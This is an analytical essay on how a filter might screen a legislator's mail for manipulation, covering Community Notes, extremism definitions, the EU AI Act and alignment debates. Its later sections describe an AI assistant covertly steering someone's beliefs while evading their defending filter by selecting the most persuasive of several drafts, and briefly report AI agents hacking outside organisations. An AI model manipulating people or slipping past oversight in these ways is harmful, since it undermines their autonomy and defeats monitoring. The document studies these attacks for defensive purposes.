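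The model has no labels showing which raters are left-wing or right-wing. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, then finds the terms and factors that best reproduce the ratings. People who tend to agree about notes end up close together on the line. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its note factor lies between -0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks.

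As a simplified example, suppose 100 people, 80 from one political camp and 20 from the other, rate two notes.

| | Large camp (80 raters) | Small camp (20 raters) | All raters | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 approve (90%) | 2 approve (10%) | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 56 approve (70%) | 14 approve (70%) | 70% | 70% |

A plain vote favours note A because the large camp has enough votes to decide the result alone, but averaging the two camps favours note B by 20 percentage points.

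X's model gives the same result without averaging the camps directly. In this example, the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the large camp sits at +1 on the line and the small camp at -1. A note term of 0.3 and a note factor of 0.4 then reproduce note A's ratings, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.1 for the small one. For note B, the note term is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so only note B's term clears the threshold of 0.40.

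The real model adds a penalty for large values, and the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the factor. The model therefore tends to attribute a note's popularity to viewpoint where possible. Laprevotte calculates that each note also starts with the equivalent of about nine ratings of zero. With these penalties, and the raters' positions held fixed, the note terms in the example fall to about 0.27 for A and 0.44 for B. If only half as many people had rated note B, in the same proportions, its note term would be about 0.39 and X would not publish it.

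### What gets published, and about whom

According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's readers have already seen it. Meta publishes 6 per cent. Many notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that fell short only on the model's note term, and a third of them had a high enough average rating but too few ratings.

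Disagreement explains other failures. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) sorted notes by topic in *Two Fault Lines* and found that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams, 8.7 per cent about climate and 6.3 per cent about Israel and Gaza. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) similarly concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit its effectiveness on polarising subjects. A filter built this way would work well against fraud but would often give the legislator no verdict on claims about the nuclear bill.

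The notes that do appear seem to be accurate and effective. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which published notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. Requiring agreement across camps therefore seems to let through few bad notes while blocking or delaying many good ones.

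The notes system also produces unequal outcomes for the two parties. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Of all these notes, 60 per cent were about posts by Republicans, but the share rose to 70 per cent among notes that reached helpful status. The system therefore flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

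A surplus of Republicans on X doesn't explain this, since Democrats outnumbered them in a random sample of posts. A surplus of Democrats among note writers doesn't explain it either. If they were writing many weak notes about Republicans, those notes should fail more often when Republicans rate them, but 10.4 per cent of the notes on Republican posts succeeded, compared with 6.8 per cent of those on Democratic posts.

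Renault and colleagues conclude that biased raters can't account for the difference. This seems right for bias that divides left from right, which the model corrects for. But the model wouldn't correct a prejudice shared by active raters in both camps, and those raters don't represent the public. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of them casts most of the ratings. Still, a setter who replaces fact-checkers with cross-camp agreement hoping for equal outcomes will probably be disappointed.

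### AI note writers

Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI. Before that, an account that was apparently a bot had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams by March 2025, of which 3.1 per cent went live, Fortune (2025) reported. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. On an online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, the share of AI-written notes peaked at 59 per cent on 5 May.

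Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, describe a system at X in which AI may propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones everyone sees. An AI writer's quota depends on how often its notes succeed. This is a sensible way to save the raters' time, but it probably also draws AI writers towards subjects where agreement is easy.

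Control over the supply of notes matters even if the raters are scrupulous, because they can reject a bad note but can't approve one that nobody has written. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted only 27 enrolled AI accounts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that by October, X itself was running the six AI writers that dominated the system. X thus has a central role in writing notes for a system designed to do without a central judge, and it influences which posts receive a correction at all. The setter in the legislator's office had the same power when choosing which letters went to the fact-checker. X has published the software for an AI writer and releases the data on notes and ratings, so outsiders can at least look for a pattern.

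### New and minority views

The calculation for notes A and B doesn't depend on which note is true. Suppose note A correctly reports a new finding about reactor safety that the small camp dislikes. It will get the same ratings as propaganda for the large camp, so X's rule will treat the two alike. If the small camp later accepts the finding, the note will pass, but the legislator votes next week. The rule requires agreement between the camps, and people are slow to agree on facts that challenge somebody's opinion.

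A view that few people in either camp hold fares worse. If 5 per cent of each camp agrees with message 4, it has equal support on both sides but only 5 per cent approval overall. A filter that delivers only letters both camps endorse would block it, while a filter that delivers letters by default and flags only factual claims both camps reject would let it through, provided that raters judge its facts and not whether the letter is reasonable.

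A single line can also hide a disagreement that isn't about left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two coordinates instead of one. The second coordinate clearly improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, they found that X had published 71.5 per cent of the fifth that divided raters least on the second coordinate and 11.7 per cent of the fifth that divided them most.

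This doesn't show that X wrongly suppressed those notes. Their note terms were also low in the two-coordinate version, and some of the notes may have been unhelpful. But X's one-line model can't distinguish a note that bores everyone from one that appeals strongly to people on the left and right who distrust institutions. The nuclear debate may well divide people this way, since much of it is about whether to believe the regulator. If the second coordinate were added to the rule, the rule could require agreement on both coordinates, which would make publication harder still, or accept agreement on either, which would let more notes through. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

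Finally, a system can make dissent rarer by rewarding agreement. In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score that rises when a user's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Posts on controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes.

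Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the new score may not be the only cause of the shift. The researchers found that existing users shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that the change came at least partly from people rating differently, not only from who joined. They propose scoring raters by how consistent their ratings are, given their viewpoint, instead of by how often they side with the eventual outcome. Reliable dissenters would then keep their influence over which notes appear, though a note that only dissenters found helpful would still miss the threshold.

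## How to judge by extremism or expected harm

Fact-checking can't settle a moral claim like the one in message 4. A setter who still wants to protect the legislator from such letters could flag messages that are extreme or likely to lead to harm. Governments have written rules of both kinds. The UK has an official definition of extremism, and the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm.

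### Three meanings of "extreme"

People call a view extreme because it is far from average opinion, because it opposes certain political values, or because it advocates violence.

Distance from average opinion looks like the most neutral of these standards, since a setter can measure it with a survey. The rule might flag any letter whose conclusion fewer than 5 per cent of the public share. Nobody has to decide whether the conclusion is right, but the rule makes current opinion the limit of what is acceptable, and opinion changes. In 1832, the MP Henry Hunt presented a petition to the House of Commons asking for votes for unmarried women who owned enough property, and other members mocked it. British women have had the vote on the same terms as men since 1928, and the extreme position now is that they should not. This filter would have flagged a letter in favour of women's suffrage in 1832,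 but today it would pass the same letter and flag one against.

The filter would flag Message 4 because hardly anyone shares its view, and its author could not change that by arguing more carefully. The rule can also fail a swap test. Suppose 3 per cent of the public think that every plant must close whatever the cost, and 8 per cent think that every plant must stay open whatever the risk. The filter would hold back a letter arguing for the first view and deliver one arguing for the second. The setter also has to choose whose opinions to average, because a view that is rare in the country may be common in the legislator's party or in the towns around the plants. A filter could instead measure distance from the legislator's own expected view, but that raises other problems. The rule also helps keep unpopular views unpopular, because people who never see the case for a view are unlikely to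 adopt it.

The second meaning appears in the definition that the UK government used before 2024. *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), by the law firm Withers, quotes the 2015 version, which begins "the vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values". Those values included democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance between faiths. The Politics.co.uk guide *What is extremism?* is even looser and refers to "conventional values", which comes close to average opinion again.

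A rule like this explicitly protects a particular viewpoint. The reverse rule would flag vocal support for democracy and catch entirely different people. Many readers will not mind this, and even Patten's theory of neutrality makes an exception of this kind. The danger is that whoever writes the list of fundamental values could add "energy security" and treat most opponents of the nuclear bill as extremists.

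Message 4 passes the 2015 list, because asking a legislator to close power stations doesn't oppose democracy. Suppose its author added that courts should be able to overrule voters on nuclear waste, since future generations have no vote. Some people would call that an attack on democracy, and others would compare it to a bill of rights.

Advocating violence comes closest to being a matter of conduct. A rule against letters that threaten or call for violence applies in the same way to supporters and opponents of nuclear power, since a supporter could threaten protesters as easily as an opponent could urge an attack on a plant. Whoever sets the rule still has to decide whether cutting a power line is violence, and has to exempt letters that ask the government to send troops abroad, but can do both without taking a position on nuclear power.

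All four letters to the legislator pass this test, as would nearly all manipulative mail, because a skilled manipulator rarely needs to mention violence. Someone who openly argues for violence may not be using any trick. The office may have good reasons to pass threats to the police, but it would be screening for danger rather than manipulation.

### The UK's definition of extremism

David Cameron's government tried to put a definition of extremism into law. In 2015 and again in 2016, it promised a counter-extremism bill with new powers against groups and speakers who were not breaking existing laws, but it never introduced one. In 2016, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the government for lacking a sufficiently precise definition.

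A later Conservative government settled for a definition without legal force, which helps departments decide whom to meet, fund or give a platform. Under the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, published that March, extremism means promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to do one of three things:

1. negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms
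2. undermine, overturn or replace the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy and democratic rights
3. intentionally create a permissive environment for others to do either of these.

The accompanying guidance narrows this considerably. "Intolerance" means an actively repressive approach, not strong dislike. Holding any belief is never extremism, and neither is lawful protest or campaigning to change the law. Officials should look first at a person's intention and, if that is unclear, look for a pattern of extreme behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months.

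The definition therefore combines the second and third meanings. It names a political system to protect, but it mostly concerns how people attack that system, and it exempts parties that want to change the constitution by democratic means. Message 4 is clearly not extremist by this standard. The version that would let courts overrule voters is not extremist either, provided the author pursues the change lawfully.

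Critics mostly object to its breadth. Humanists UK, in *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024), welcomed some aspects but found parts of it broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, reports that the human rights barrister Adam Wagner called it "too wide" because it might cover social media platforms, venues and universities that host many viewpoints. The third aim raises this concern because the government's examples include giving extremists an "uncritical platform" and consistently associating with them without challenging them. A filter that borrowed this aim might flag a constituent who forwarded an article without criticising it enough.

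In *New UK Definition of Extremism*, Lowe argues that the definition's wording covers groups that people would not normally consider extremist, and recommends basing it instead on four ideologies that pose a direct threat. This would probably make the definition more precise but less neutral, because it would name the ideologies it targets.

The best argument for a government definition of extremism is that a government may choose its own partners. *Redefining Extremism*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts this but doubts that the government needs a definition to do it. In 2011, the government stopped funding STREET, a mentoring programme for teenagers in London, without giving an official reason, and it could do so again. The argument also doesn't apply to a filter, because a group that loses its grant can still write to a legislator, while a filter would stop the letter.

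The current government has kept the definition, which an earlier one wrote. In February 2026, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that there were no plans to change it, and defended it as based on behaviours and not on specific ideologies (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate*, 2026). The following month, the Labour government promised to "embed" it across government, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government's new counter-extremism measures called 'Prevent on steroids'*.

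Officials may not apply the definition evenly. When Michael Gove introduced it in 2024, he named several Muslim organisations that the government would hold to account under it. Middle East Eye reports that two of them challenged him to repeat his remarks outside Parliament, where he would have had no legal immunity, and that he did not.

In November 2026, Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* described an internal report that draws on the definition. The document reportedly lists concern about immigration and opposition to liberal interpretations of gender roles among features associated with Christian extremism, alongside antisemitism and white supremacy. A lawyer at Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, saw this as evidence of institutional bias. But the document also says Christian nationalism is "not intrinsically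 extremist", and suggests support for violence or for overthrowing democracy as the dividing line.

A careful official can distinguish a feature associated with extremism from the criterion that defines it, but a detector may not. Software trained on extremist texts could easily learn to flag concern about immigration, because that concern is visible in a letter and the writer's intention often isn't. To apply the test of three instances in six months, the filter would need to keep records on every correspondent.

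People make similar mistakes. Middle East Eye reports that 90 per cent of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 to Prevent, the UK's counter-radicalisation programme, were found not to be counterterrorism concerns. That may be tolerable for referrals, which only lead to a closer look. A blocking filter with the same record would hold back nine harmless letters for every dangerous one.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

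The EU has combined a test of method with a test of harm to try to avoid judging opinions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain AI systems rather than messages, so it could apply to the AI that wrote message 3 or to the legislator's filter, but not to a parent who writes their own letter. A setter could still use its conditions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the Act's prohibitions, but they are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A system violates the ban only if it meets every condition and a plausible causal link connects them.

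**Technique.** The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which resemble the philosophers' accounts of bypassed reason, hidden influence and trickery. Subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. No human has to intend the manipulation or deception, because a system may learn such techniques from its training data. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may be outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards.

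The technique must have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Allowing either one suits a filter, which can't detect a sender's motives, because the setter would need to show only a likely effect. But experiments with manipulative cues suggest that a technique's presence is a poor guide to its effect, so the setter would need separate evidence of each.

**Material distortion of behaviour.** The distortion must be substantial. The European Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which forbids commercial practices that are likely to make people buy what they otherwise wouldn't. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. They use their own judgement to decide how an average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", would typically react. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they can consider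 the likely effect on that person instead.

The Commission also cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. This principle could cover message 3, which would pass any check of individual facts. However, it is easier to apply to shopping than to politics. An authority can tell roughly what customers would choose if a hotel didn't hide its compulsory fees, but not what an average legislator wants from an energy policy.

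The distortion must result from the technique appreciably **impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision**, and it must lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The second condition excludes little, since every successful argument meets it. The first depends on what "informed" means, which for the Commission includes understanding the relevant information, the options, and the risks and benefits of each. Supporters and opponents of the nuclear bill disagree about these things. The Commission also counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, so political persuasion is not exempt at this stage.

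Lawful persuasion is exempt. As the Commission describes it, the persuader is open about the attempt, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves, but may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can matter too. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. A practice is also more likely to count as persuasion if it obeys other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and targeted political advertising.

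Either side of a debate can pass most of these tests. An industry group that put its name on message 3 and disclosed the AI's role would have a good claim to be persuading lawfully. The Commission also describes manipulation as often benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense, and persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties". This contrast suits politics badly, because an honest campaigner may well want a legislator to do something that will make the legislator lose their seat.

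**Significant harm.** Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Authorities consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts.

One of the Commission's examples shows how much depends on this condition. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the long-term health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. A chatbot that used the same techniques to get people to start smoking would presumably be illegal. Treating the two differently would fail a swap test, but few people would object, because few dispute that smoking is harmful.

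The first revision of the Act seems to have left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, lists 11 changes made by an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, and none of them affects that wording. The regulation added two bans to Article 5, both applying from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The first ban, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, depends on what the material shows and whether the person consented. Legislators agreed that this material was harmful, so they could name it in the ban without also requiring a technique of influence or separate proof of harm.

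The original bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The first enforcement test, covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, not manipulation. It is therefore too early to know how strictly authorities will read "significant harm". *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by Sciences Po's law clinic and the European consumer organisation BEUC, found Article 5 hard to apply to AI companions because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative.

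### A scam and a change of mind

A financial scam is the easiest case for a harm criterion. Digital Watch's *Consumer groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* reports that the groups' complaints to EU authorities cited nearly 900 suspected fraudulent advertisements in 13 countries. Suppose one of these advertisements persuades a pensioner to put €20,000 into a fund that doesn't exist. Once the pensioner learns the truth, they will agree that this was harmful, and so will people of every political party. Anyone can also check how much money was lost.

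Suppose message 3 persuades the legislator, who had meant to vote against the nuclear bill, to vote for it. Supporters of the bill will think the message did good, and opponents will think it did harm. The legislator may never regret the vote, and if they do, it may be because someone else has since persuaded them.

The setter could try to judge letters by their estimated consequences. Suppose both sides agree that a serious accident would kill 5,000 people, and that closing the plants would cause 10 deaths from air pollution because other power stations would burn more fuel. Opponents put the chance of an accident during the extension at 1 in 100, which gives 50 expected deaths. Supporters put it at 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.5. A rule against letters expected to cause more deaths than they prevent would therefore count every letter for the bill as harmful if the setter used the opponents'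 estimate, and every letter against it if the setter used the supporters', regardless of the letters' quality.

Harm is even harder to judge when the belief is a moral one. If message 4 convinced the legislator that the present generation has no right to leave waste behind, no accident rate could show whether the legislator was worse off for believing it. The setter might reply that acquiring a belief through manipulation is harmful in itself. That is reasonable, but it makes the harm condition redundant, because every message that met the earlier conditions would also meet the harm condition.

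The European Commission mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on injury, illness and financial loss. When it discusses political views, it usually connects them with violence, as in its example of a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants towards extremist views, including violence against part of the population. But it also mentions social polarisation as a possible result of exploiting vulnerable groups, and elections as a sensitive context in which false information is likely to have serious consequences. An authority that wanted to treat a change of political opinion as harmful could find some support in these passages.

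### What a narrow harm condition can do

Defenders of a harm condition can accept that harm is a value judgement and still think the condition restrains whoever sets the standard. Article 5(1)(a) requires harm in addition to an improper technique, so an authority can't ban a system merely because it dislikes the result or merely because the technique is improper.

How well this works depends on how narrowly the rule defines harm. Suppose supporters and opponents of the bill each send 500 letters. On each side, 50 letters are manipulative, and two of those 50 are scams that ask for donations to a campaign that doesn't exist. The setter favours the bill and sincerely believes its defeat would do serious harm. The table shows how many letters each rule would block if the setter applied it without mistakes.

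| Rule | Supporters' letters blocked | Opponents' letters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the setter's opinion | 2 | 500 |
| Manipulative | 50 | 50 |
| Manipulative and harmful, in the setter's opinion | 2 | 50 |
| Manipulative and likely to cause injury or financial loss to the reader | 2 | 2 |

Requiring both manipulation and harm saves 450 of the opponents' letters from the filter, so the defenders are right that the combination limits the setter's power. But it doesn't make the setter neutral. If harm is left open-ended, the combined rule is far more lopsided than a rule against manipulation alone, because it exempts nearly all the manipulation on the setter's own side. Only a short, fixed list of harms that both sides recognise removes the imbalance. Such a list still contains values, such as the view that people should not lose their savings to fraud, but people can share those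 values without taking a side on nuclear power.

A filter using the narrow rule also delivers 96 of the 100 manipulative letters. It would deliver Message 3 even if the industry group had hidden its name, because voting for the bill neither injures the legislator nor costs them money.

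## How to use the principal's own reflection as the standard

Many of the difficulties in judging methods and harms arise because the setter has to decide which fears are fitting, which missing facts matter or which results are bad. The legislator could decide instead, but may be a poor judge of a manipulative letter just after reading it, so one would have to ask what they would think under better conditions. Idealised deliberation is the reasoning a person would do with ample time, information and freedom from interference. By this standard, a message is manipulative if it moves the principal away from the conclusion they would reach through idealised deliberation, and legitimate if it moves them towards it.

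The idea comes up mostly among AI alignment researchers, who want to know how an advanced AI could talk to people without manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a version in which an imaginary copy of the person can reflect forever in good circumstances.

Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* gives a reason to prefer this standard to a list of forbidden methods. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid tricks, threats and slanted information, but it would not need them if it could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that we have to look at what the AI led the person to believe, value or do, and compare that with an idealised version of the same outcome.

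The standard seems to work for the four messages. With enough time and information, the legislator would check the engineer's figure in message 1 and discard it. They would weigh the evacuation in message 2 against the chance of an accident and decide how much fear it deserved. They would find the facts that the industry group's AI left out of message 3. And they might agree with message 4, even if few people share its view today.

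The filter would have to apply the standard to every belief that a letter affects, including beliefs about how much electricity the plants produce, as well as to the legislator's vote. Suppose the legislator would support the extension after full reflection. The engineer's false figure then moves their vote toward the one they would cast on reflection, and a filter that checked only the vote would count the false figure as good advice.

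### Dai's attack and Dai's filter

Paul Christiano described a future in which automated systems read most of his messages before he does and tell him what effect the sender intends. Wei Dai asked how that could work against a patient attacker. In Dai's example, the attacker tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for a very long time, and to make him as likely as possible to adopt some ideology and spread it to his friends, without alerting his filter.

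The assistant would imitate a normal conversation about what people ought to do. It might well rely on a false philosophical claim whose error neither Christiano nor his AI could detect. Dai argued that detecting it would require knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out. In the legislator's office, the attack might be a long series of letters like message 4, each reading like a sincere argument about duties to later generations.

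Dai tried to imagine a filter that could stop this. The recipient's AI would model what each correspondent might naturally say, and treat anything outside or at the edge of that range as a sign that an AI had already manipulated them. This filter compares what people say with what they would be expected to say, whereas a rule about extremism compares it with the average view.

This standard causes problems when people change their minds. If the engineer who wrote message 1 came to oppose the extension after a career in the industry, the filter would treat the new letter as suspicious because of that change. The engineer's own AI might warn that sending it would raise the risk of being blocked in future. Dai feared that moral and philosophical progress would then depend more on what filters predict than on what people think. A bad filter might also be impossible to repair, because nobody could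 tell an attempt to improve its model from another attack.

### What an equally capable defender can predict

Christiano replied that he would rather look directly at a message's effects than guess whether its sender is malicious or compromised. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker writes many drafts of a letter and picks the one most likely to mislead the legislator, an equally capable AI on the legislator's side can also predict that the letter will mislead. It can then warn the legislator or hold the letter back. If the danger is that the legislator will draw a false inference, Christiano would prefer that the AI explain the possible error.

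Dai asked how an AI could calculate a message's departure from idealised deliberation. Christiano answered with a simple case, which uses three quantities:

- X is the judgement that the principal would reach after idealised deliberation.
- X' is the judgement that the principal actually reaches, after ordinary deliberation among other people.
- X'' is the AI's best guess about X once it has seen X'.

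An attacker sends a message M to distort X', hoping that X'' will move too. Christiano claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, M can't push X'' in any direction the attacker can predict.

The proof takes two lines. Let I stand for all the information that the attacker has, including the content of M and its likely effects. Before the AI sees the principal's reaction, its best guess is the expected value of X given I, written E[X | I]. Afterwards, its best guess is X'' = E[X | I, X']. Averaged over all the reactions that the principal might have, the second guess equals the first:

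E[X'' | I] = E[ E[X | I, X'] | I ] = E[X | I]

If the attacker could foresee that the AI's estimate would rise, the AI could foresee it too, and would already have raised the estimate.

For example, suppose X is the legislator's support for the bill on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's initial guess is 50. Ordinary deliberation is unreliable, so the AI moves only halfway towards the number the legislator reports. If the legislator reports 70, the AI's new guess is 60. Now suppose the legislator reads a letter, and both the attacker and the AI know that it adds 15 points to the legislator's support. The legislator reports 85, the AI subtracts the 15, and its guess is again 60.

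A letter may also confuse the legislator, making their report weaker evidence of what they would think on reflection. If the AI therefore moves only a fifth of the way from 50 to the corrected figure of 70, its guess is 54. Christiano similarly argues that a message with a predictable effect on X' makes X' less informative. An attacker who can't steer the AI may still make it pay less attention to the person it serves.

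This result protects the AI's estimate but not the legislator's belief. In the example, the AI's estimate is still 60, while the legislator, who casts the vote, believes 85. A filter can use the calculation to detect that a letter has opened a gap between X' and X'', but it still has to respond to that gap.

Christiano listed three complications. Nobody has defined the idealised process. An AI that defers to a person should not simply treat that person's judgement as evidence. Other people's behaviour also provides evidence about X, which an attacker may understand better than the defender. He thought the problem was not especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with, and compared it to computer security.

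### Twenty letters that push the same way

Dai's attacker doesn't need to write anything that an ordinary person wouldn't. Christiano suggested picturing the attack as selection, in which the AI drafts several plausible messages and sends whichever most favours its side. For example, suppose natural letters shift the legislator's support for the bill by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The most favourable of five such letters will shift it by about 1.16 points on average.

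| Letters sent | Average total shift if the attacker sends the best of five each time | Typical drift from unselected letters (standard deviation) | Chance that unselected letters go that far the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 4.5 | 1 in 10 million |

A single selected letter doesn't stand out, because one unselected letter in eight has at least as large an effect. But the effects of selected letters add up, and after twenty of them the attacker has moved the legislator by about 23 points. The effects of twenty unselected letters would partly cancel out, typically leaving a shift of about 4.5 points in one direction or the other. Christiano expected a defender to notice after a few such messages that the errors kept going in the same direction, and to treat further ones as particularly harmful.

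A more cautious attacker could choose between only two drafts each time. Twenty letters would then shift opinion by about 11 points. About one in 170 series of unselected letters would shift it that much by chance, so an office with a thousand regular correspondents would see several. The attacker could also send each letter under a different name, and the filter would then find the pattern only by adding up the effects of letters from apparently unrelated people.

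Christiano then conceded a more fundamental difficulty. Suppose there is no attacker and the case for the bill is good, so natural letters shift support by 1.16 points on average instead of 0. Twenty of them will also move the legislator by about 23 points. The defender can see that each letter favours the bill but cannot tell whether letters favour it surprisingly often, because only the attacker has seen the discarded drafts.

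Interpreting such a series requires an assumption about how strong each side's arguments are. Expecting natural letters to average zero means assuming that supporters and opponents have equally good arguments, and expecting any other average means assuming that one side's are better. Applying the standard therefore depends on a viewpoint judgement, even though whoever chooses the expected average may consider it a technical setting.

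Christiano thought this problem could arise only if the right conclusion depends on something other people know and the principal and their AI do not, or if the principal wants to defer to a process that includes other people. Legislators are usually in both situations. They rely on engineers to explain what happens inside a reactor and on residents to explain what an evacuation would mean for them, and they are supposed to listen to constituents even when an adviser is better informed.

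He also suspected that he and Dai had been discussing different situations. He had pictured people who go about their business and put off hard moral questions until after a dangerous period of technological change. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried more that people would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. Waiting might be sensible advice for someone who wants to settle their philosophy of life, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to vote next week.

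### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Idealised deliberation is hard to predict, so some researchers have looked for a baseline that is easier to observe. Max Harms proposed comparing the values a person will probably have, given how the AI behaves, with the values they would probably have if the AI did nothing. His formula scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and a lower score means more manipulation.

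Harms himself calls the comparison a bad choice, since it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what somebody wants. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plans, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about the animals' suffering. Byrnes then acknowledged that his objection might be overstated.

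Harms was writing about an AI's own behaviour, but a setter could apply the same comparison to letters by asking what the legislator would value if a letter had never arrived. Messages 1 and 3, a false statistic and a one-sided selection, would pass because they change only the legislator's view of the facts. Message 4 is an honest moral argument, but it argues openly for a different value, so it would fail if it convinced the legislator.

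It would work even worse as a rule for the filter itself. A filter that stops a manipulative letter leaves the legislator with different values from those they would have had without it, so by this measure the filter is the manipulator. Harms accepted this objection when a commenter raised it. He added that, in the limit, such an AI might manipulate its principals on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them. He suggested comparing values only over the next short step in time, which would let the AI help with defences. (He has since discarded the larger formula to which the comparison belonged, after finding a serious error in another part of it.)

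### An AI that doesn't care what the person concludes

Another approach is to remove the AI's motive to manipulate. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) points out that a machine that learns its values from people has a reason to manipulate the learning, because it acts on its current values while it learns its future ones. He presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem entirely. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) find several further pitfalls for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it.

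Applied to persuasion, indifference means the AI gives people relevant information without trying to bring about any particular belief or desire. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but would make the AI useless for its most important job, explaining surprising truths. In his view, nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. He would prefer an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and looks for ways to correct them.

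One commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to influence their conclusion. Another pointed out that a conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and may be unable to tell that the theory is false. The compromise seems sound for questions where people can fully understand an argument and still reject it, as when a legislator understands the case for closing every plant but votes to keep them open.

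Indifference is far too strict a test for incoming letters, because all four letter writers want the legislator to vote a certain way, as does nearly everyone else who writes to a legislator. It is much more promising as a requirement for the filter, which shouldn't favor any outcome of the vote. An indifferent filter would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be aimed at a particular outcome. Armstrong says that techniques of this kind can at best turn manipulation into a random walk instead of a process directed at a goal. The example of the twenty letters suggests that this would be a large improvement.

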